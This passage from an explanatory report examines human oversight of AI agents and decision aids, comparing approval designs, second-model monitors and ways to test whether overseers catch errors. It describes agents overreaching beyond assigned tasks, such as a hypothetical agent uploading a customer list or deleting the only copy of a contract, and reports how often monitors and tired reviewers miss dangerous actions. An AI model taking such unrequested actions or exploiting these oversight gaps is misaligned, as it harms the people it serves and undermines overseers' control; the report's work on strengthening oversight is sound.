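Experienced users give agents more freedom but interrupt them more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each action to stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17%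 happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. We also can't tell from the data how many errors these users let pass.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the current design of agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them. In their view, agents need supervision while they are running. Developers can't test every sequence of actions beforehand, because an agent is useful when nobody has to specify the sequence, and reviewing the final output is too late to prevent an error such as deleting a database.

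Their next premise is that this supervision demands more than people can give. The user has to pursue her own goal, answer permission requests, remember the plan and follow a dense stream of reasoning and actions. The developers' shortcuts and the fall in the testers' catch rate within a single session support this premise well.

There is weaker evidence that long use erodes people's judgment and skill, the problem Bainbridge described in control rooms. Mitchell and colleagues cite two studies. One is the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result a later Norwegian trial did not reproduce. The other found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither study followed people who supervise agents. Fatigue after 50 prompts also differs from lost skill, because fatigue may pass after a night's sleep.

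The argument ends with a feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and train on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, with evidence for parts of it, such as users' preference for models that agree with them, but not for the whole loop in working agents.

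They answer three alternative views, including the view that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine only returns pages to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Experienced users have changed how they supervise Claude Code, which suggests that people do adapt but doesn't show that they catch more errors.

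Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs are necessary, but dispute the view that they will solve the problem. They argue that a tired person won't use them well and that no display can fix an employer's targets or schedules. The finding that one interface made people faster and more confident without making them more accurate supports their argument.

The third objection is that well-aligned agents won't need oversight. The paper responds that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that laws already require oversight, and that training on the preferences of inattentive people would reproduce the problem. This response is convincing for current agents, but it doesn't show that people should do most of the checking, since a second model could check without getting tired.

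Their proposals include having users record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, grouping related actions for review, and scheduling breaks and unaided work. They also propose that no one who gains from approving the output should oversee the agent. Recording a view first had mixed results in earlier experiments, and users who had to do it for hundreds of small actions would probably turn the feature off. It seems better suited to a few important decisions.

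### An invented case: 200 requests a day

An office manager uses an agent that asks for her approval 200 times a day, and 198 of these requests are harmless. One of the remaining two would upload a customer list to a public file-sharing site because the company's drive is down. The other would delete a folder that looks like old drafts but holds the only copy of a signed contract.

**Approving every step.** At ten seconds each, the requests take her 33 minutes. Reading each for a minute would take three hours and 20 minutes. If she approves them all in one session, the harmful ones arrive at random times, and she catches as many as Anthropic's testers did, her chance of stopping each one is

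$$\frac{50}{200} \times 0.17 + \frac{150}{200} \times 0.05 = 0.08$$

On average, 1.84 of the two harmful actions go through. She might care more about her own customers than the testers cared about a test project, but these requests are less obviously dangerous than the ones the testers saw.

**Approving by level of risk.** A person approves only the consequential steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Consequential steps may be rare. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the company's model classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible.

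Suppose the manager's agent asks about 20 uploads, deletions and payments a day, including both harmful ones. At a minute each, she can review them in 20 minutes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent which asks less often can be safer, because attention is limited and a reviewer who gets fewer requests still reads them. But if she does no better than the testers did early in a session, she stops 17% of the harmful actions, and on average 1.66 of the two go through. Asking less often helps a great deal only if she uses the time to check each request properly. The rule that decides when the agent asks will also miss any harmful step it rates as safe.

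**Setting limits in advance.** The manager could forbid all uploads to outside sites. If the company's network enforces the rule, the upload fails every time, and the rule needs none of her attention after the first few minutes. But it will also block some legitimate uploads, and it won't stop the deletion or anything else she didn't think to forbid.

People are reluctant to decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them.

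| Group | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Approved when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model decided which actions to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Set rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who set rules got fewer prompts than those who approved everything, yet they approved more of the overreaching actions they saw. They may have felt protected already because they had asked to be consulted, though the experiment didn't test this. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rule-setting group, which weakens the comparison. Not every approval was a mistake, since a traveller might welcome an unrequested call to confirm her flight. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that fewer prompts make people more careful. The 16 "never" rules automatically blocked 31 actions.

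Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses "intervenability" to mean a system's support for temporary human intervention, after which the automation resumes. An emergency stop, by contrast, ends the process. The driver of a self-parking car might pause it while children walk past, briefly take the wheel, or make it keep further from a tree. Similarly, the office manager could pause her agent, rename a file herself and let it continue.

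An overseer first has to notice that something is wrong, and planned checkpoints help with this. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. The checkpoints saved the most time when the agent had gone wrong early. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes holding only the actions that depend on the one awaiting approval, which reduces the pressure to decide quickly.

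Undoing an action takes even less effort. If deleted folders go to a recycle bin for 30 days, she can recover the contract if she notices within that time that it is missing. But she can't take back the customer list once a stranger has downloaded it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as writing a draft instead of sending an email.

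**Review by a second model.** Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate model to check each action and block dangerous ones. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. At that rate, about one harmful action would get past it every 4.5 days in the office manager's case. The experiment doesn't show how often auto mode blocks harmless commands.

A person who checks actions after such a model catches few of the ones it misses. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If the model leaves the decision to her, she may also approve actions it was right to flag. In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to people, who approved 46% of them. If the office manager approved the same share of what her second model flagged, about one harmful action a day would go through instead of 0.22. It is safer if she can't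 approve the worst kinds of action with a click. Auto mode blocks such approval for one category of actions, which includes sending company secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do this has to leave the mode or run the command herself.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in these results. Its figures from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

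**Review after the fact.** The office manager might spend 15 minutes reading a summary at the end of the day. By then both harmful actions have taken effect. She could restore the deleted folder if she notices the deletion, but the summary may record it only as "tidied old drafts". As with the prescription audits, the main benefit is that she can spot repeated faults and change the rules for the next day.

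| Design | Her attention each day | Harmful actions that take effect (of 2) | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 33 minutes | 1.84 | Those late in a long session, or spread over several steps |
| Approve by risk | 20 minutes | 1.66 | Steps the rule rates as safe |
| Limits in advance | Almost none after setup | 1 | Anything the limits permit |
| Pause and undo | Only when she notices a problem | 2, one recoverable | Irreversible steps and losses nobody notices |
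| Second model | Occasional blocked actions | 0.22 if she never overrules it | Actions the model misjudges |
| Review afterwards | 15 minutes | 2, one recoverable | Whatever the summary leaves out |

The designs work better together. The network rule stops the upload, the second model stops the deletion 89% of the time, and the recycle bin gives her a month to recover the contract if the model misses it. She can spend her half hour on the morning's plan and the few irreversible steps. None of the automatic checks would have helped the family at the aquarium, because estimating a ticket price is neither dangerous nor forbidden. For anyone to catch the guess, the agent has to list it among its assumptions, and someone who cares about the answer has to read the list.

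## How to test an oversight arrangement

The office manager could compare her options only because the example included numbers, such as how many harmful requests arrive each day and what share of them she stops. A real deployer has to measure these. The easiest figures to collect are how often people override the system and how much they say they trust it, but neither shows whether people catch the system's errors.

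### Why override rates and trust ratings mislead

Suppose radiologists at two hospitals each override 30 of an AI tool's 1,000 outputs. The first hospital's tool is wrong about 30 scans, and its radiologist overrides exactly those. The second hospital's tool is wrong about 150, and its radiologist is so tired that her 30 overrides are no better than random. On average, she corrects four or five errors and turns about 25 right answers into wrong ones. Both hospitals have an override rate of 3%, even though the first radiologist corrects every error and the second adds more errors than she corrects.

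A high override rate is no easier to interpret than a low one. Judges often override risk scores, but *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) found little evidence on when this improves or worsens decisions.

Trust ratings measure how people feel about a system, which may differ from how they act. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that someone may distrust a system but have to rely on it, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with her. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In the puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but left their confidence almost unchanged. Reading an explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

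### Separating right advice from wrong advice

A better test measures separately how often people decide correctly when the AI is right and when it is wrong. A second experiment in the same paper shows why overall accuracy isn't enough. Groups of 20 people solved puzzles with an AI that was right 60% of the time. One group saw a written explanation with each answer, and another saw the probability the AI gave to each option. The last column is a projection for an AI that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would behave the same way.

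| What people saw with the answer | Right when the AI was right | Right when it was wrong | Overall (AI 60% right) | Overall (AI 90% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 77.4% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 72.0% |

People did better with the probabilities in the experiment, but a deployer with a more accurate AI might be better off with the explanations. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance, and people might check the AI less if it were usually right. Still, a deployer who has both figures can at least estimate which would work better with its own AI.

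These figures don't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. For that, people have to give an answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews. Researchers can then calculate two measures:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{began wrong when the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{kept her own right answer}}{\text{began right when the AI was wrong}}$$

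In a hypothetical test, a doctor reads 200 X-rays with help from an AI. On 140 of them, both are right at first. On 30, she is wrong and the AI is right, and she switches to its answer on 24, so her relative AI reliance is 80%. On 20, she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer on only 8, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. Her overall accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, one point above the AI's 85%, even though she gives up 12 of the 20 answers that could have corrected the AI.

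On the last ten X-rays, she and the AI are both wrong. These count towards neither measure because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes, researchers can't infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. A study of influence can reasonably leave them out, but a hospital should report them separately because they are errors that nobody caught. If doctors normally see the AI's answer straight away, asking them for a first answer also changes the job, so the test measures a different arrangement from the one the hospital uses.

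A person can lose accuracy by following advice too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates these losses by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task. The doctor switched to the AI's answer on 36 of the 50 X-rays where they disagreed. If she had picked those 36 at random, she would have been right on about 27 of the 50. She was right on 32, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad. Telling her how accurate the AI is could help her decide how often to follow it, but to choose better cases she needs better evidence about each X-ray.

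### Planted errors

All these measures require someone to know the right answer. Testers can make sure of this by planting known errors among a system's outputs and counting how many the overseers catch. Anthropic planted such errors when it slipped dangerous commands into its testers' coding sessions.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used the method with an AI that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and its reasons, rated how much they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They had warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but had not told them that some errors were deliberate.

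The experts caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors. A rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 for agreement counted as a catch. They also objected to 10% of the scores the AI got right. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for scores two points off to 55% for scores four points off.

A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because an overseer who objects to everything catches every error. Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that each output makes the overseer suspicious to some degree, and that she objects when her suspicion passes a threshold. Her suspicion of right outputs follows one bell curve, and her suspicion of wrong outputs follows another, further along the scale. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between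 them:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the share of errors she objects to, $F$ the share of right outputs she objects to, and $z$ the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the experts, $z(0.44) \approx -0.15$ and $z(0.10) \approx -1.28$, so

$$d' \approx -0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13 \qquad c \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.15 - 1.28) \approx 0.72$$

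Someone who couldn't tell right from wrong outputs would have a $d'$ of 0. The positive criterion means the experts leaned towards accepting outputs. Another result from the study supports the estimate of $d'$. Experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct score 77% of the time, close to the 79% that a $d'$ of 1.13 predicts.

An overseer who caught 70% of errors and objected to 32% of correct outputs would look much better on catch rate alone. But her $d'$ would be 0.99, so she would be slightly worse at telling errors from correct outputs. She would catch more errors only because she objected more often.

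Leaning towards acceptance can be reasonable. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, overseers like these experts would catch 44 errors and raise 90 false alarms. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold ($c = 0$), they would catch 71 errors and raise 257 false alarms. At that error rate, the experts' threshold is the best one if a missed error is about four times as bad as a false alarm. Their threshold may suit teaching videos, but it is far too lenient for detecting bleeds in the brain. A warning can move the threshold, but raising sensitivity ($d'$) takes better evidence, more skill or more time.

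The experts would probably catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work than they did in this test. Dong and colleagues planted only large errors and dropped those that nobody could verify from the video. Errors were also common, with up to three among the ten scores for each video.

### Noticing an error and correcting it

Experts revised 21% of their own scores where they had seen a planted error and 17% where the AI had been right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a bad output without changing their own rating. This is less worrying than it sounds, because experts scored each video before they saw the AI's score, and those who had already given the right score had no reason to change it.

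In many workplaces, the AI's output takes effect unless someone overrides it, so a reviewer who notices 44 of 100 errors and corrects half of those leaves 78 in place. A test should therefore record separately whether the reviewer noticed each error and whether the final decision was right. A hospital whose doctors notice errors but don't correct them should look at its override procedure before paying for more training.

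### Varying how well the AI performs

In Joint Activity Testing, people work with the AI on cases where it performs well, moderately or badly. Testers then plot the team's performance against the AI's and compare it with the performance of people working alone. In a good arrangement, the team does better than people alone when the AI is right, and at most slightly worse when the AI is wrong.

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) tested AI support for nurses in this way. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of how likely an emergency was, with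 AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both. The study measured performance by how much higher they rated their concern for patients who had emergencies than for the others.

Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% means that participants no longer distinguished the two kinds of patient, and a larger fall means that they worried more about the wrong patients. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference. The AI misled people on some cases that they had found easy without it.

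An average would hide the harm done when the AI misleads nurses. Suppose the AI is at its best in nine cases out of ten, where nurses do 60% better, and at its most misleading in the tenth, where they do 108% worse. The average is a gain of 43%, and a hospital that saw only this figure would probably buy the tool.

Nearly all the participants were students, and they judged records of past cases, whereas a nurse on a ward can look at the patient. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to experienced staff, but physicians and final-year students showed a similar weakness in the heart-sound trial.

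### Outcomes that nobody sees

In the field, testers often can't find out whether a decision was right, because they see only what followed from it. For example, a judge deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial might release someone who goes on to commit a crime, and the court will probably learn about it. She might also demand cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway, but nobody will ever learn of that error. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

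*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score a person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge could ignore the score.

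Staff assigned case numbers in order of arrival, so the two groups should have contained about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released. In each group, this share consists of those whom the judge released, which is visible, and those who had to post bail, which is hidden. If the visible part is larger in one group, the hidden part must be smaller by the same amount. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use this to calculate the change in unnecessary bail:

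$$\text{FP}_{\text{with}} - \text{FP}_{\text{without}} = \text{TN}_{\text{without}} - \text{TN}_{\text{with}}$$

FP (false positives) is the share of all cases in which the judge set bail unnecessarily, and TN (true negatives) the share in which she released someone who stayed out of trouble. The counts from the first 1,891 cases show how it works:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
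| Released, no new crime | 494 of 943 (52.4%) | 503 of 948 (53.1%) |
| Released, new crime | 211 of 943 (22.4%) | 202 of 948 (21.3%) |

The first row implies that unnecessary bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points, and the second shows directly that mistaken releases fell by about 1.1 points. Total errors fell by about 1.7 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points fewer to 5.5 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who analysed a slightly updated version of the data and allowed for differences between the arrested people, also found no significant improvement. The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 points more often when she saw it, so the score influenced her. The trial gives no good evidence that seeing the score made her decisions more accurate, though it can't rule out a modest benefit.

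The method needs two further conditions. The score must affect people only through the judge's decision, a condition that could fail if she told them about the score. What she learns from cases with the score must also not change how she decides cases without it. A doctor who learned from an AI which signs to look for would break this second condition, because her decisions would also improve for patients she saw without the AI. A hospital could reduce this problem by randomising doctors or wards instead of patients, but it would need many more of them.

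The trial had no group in which decisions followed the score automatically. When the score recommended release and the judge set bail, the trial couldn't show what would have happened if the defendant had been released. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst possible results of following the score in those cases. Even with this uncertainty, they found that following the score automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail than letting the judge decide.

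### What each kind of test can show

A laboratory test is the best way to find out how people respond to a particular error, because the tester chooses the error and knows the right answer. But 20 of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that experiments give participants less information than a real judge has. A field trial shows whether access to the AI changes real decisions and outcomes, but it takes a long time and will contain few severe errors.

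Audit records cover every case with little effort and can reveal changes, such as a drop in overrides after an update. They can also show that an overseer approves each case within three seconds, which is strong evidence that she isn't checking. If she takes a minute, though, the records can't show whether she was checking the case or doing something else.

Rare, severe errors are the hardest to test for. If an AI makes one in every 2,000 outputs, a trial of 1,000 cases has a 61% chance of containing none. If no severe failure occurs in $n$ cases, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. To show that fewer than one case in 10,000 ends in a severe failure, they would need about 30,000 cases without one.

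A deployer can more quickly estimate how often severe errors get past oversight by measuring the AI's error rate and the overseers' miss rate separately. It first runs the AI alone on a large archive of cases with known answers and counts the severe errors. Then it plants copies of those errors in the overseers' ordinary work and counts how many they miss. If the AI makes one severe error in 2,000 outputs and overseers miss 56% of such errors, about one output in 3,600 will contain a severe error that gets through.

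This estimate assumes that overseers stay as watchful in ordinary work as they are in the test, so it is better to plant a few errors a month for a year than 50 in an afternoon. If someone catches about half of 25 planted errors, the margin of error is about plus or minus 20 percentage points, and with 100 it is still about 10. A hospital would therefore have to combine results from several doctors, and someone would have to remove every planted error before it could affect a patient. For software agents, the safest place to plant errors is a copy of the system with no access to real accounts.

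AI Frontiers also warns against only fixing the failures that a test reveals, because every test misses some failures and fixes can introduce new ones. Testers should therefore present overseers with kinds of errors they have never seen, and measure how quickly they recover.

### Measuring fit with intention

It is harder to measure whether a system does what people intend, because they may disagree about the right result. The first step is to make them say how much each kind of mistake matters.

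Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases from a second trial of the same risk score in Utah, where judges were harsher than the score. Judges set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases without the score and 46.1% with it.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what bail is for. Some people would not offend with or without bail, and some would offend either way. Some would offend only if released without bail, and others only if they had to post it. A score that predicts what people do after release can't be used to distinguish those whom bail would deter from those who would offend regardless.

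Imai and colleagues therefore gave a numerical weight to the harm of bail itself, of new crimes, and of the regret of having made a decision when the alternative would have turned out well. They then tried many combinations of these weights. The more weight they gave to the harm of bail, the more often decisions made with the score were better than those made without it. For some combinations, they could not tell from the data which were better. So nobody can say whether the score serves a court's intentions until the court has stated them. These estimates also require an assumption that randomisation does not guarantee, which is that nothing outside the case files influenced both the judge's decision and what the person did afterwards. The assumption is plausible here because Utah's judges decided from written files, which the researchers also had.

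Another test is to change the intention and keep the case the same. Dong and colleagues had their AI score 32 teaching videos twice, once for a middle-school pupil and once for a first-year university student. A system that takes account of the teacher's purpose should give different scores. The AI's vocabulary scores averaged 1.43 points higher for the university student, and they moved in the expected direction for 25 of the 32 videos. Human raters' scores also rose, but by only 0.57 points. The AI's pacing scores moved in the expected direction for only 15 videos. So the AI took account of the intended learner in judging vocabulary, perhaps too strongly, but did not do so reliably in judging pacing. The hospital with the discharge tool could run a similar test by telling the tool that a patient has nobody at home and checking whether its recommendation changes.

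The hospital would also need to decide whose judgment to use as the standard. It could ask managers, doctors and patients to judge the same 100 recommendations and report a separate score for each group. Even people with the same role may disagree. In the EduPanel study, the experts scored the same videos with the same guide and the same intended learners in mind, but their agreement before they saw the AI's scores was only 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The hospital should therefore check how often doctors disagree with each other before it blames the tool for disagreeing with one of them.
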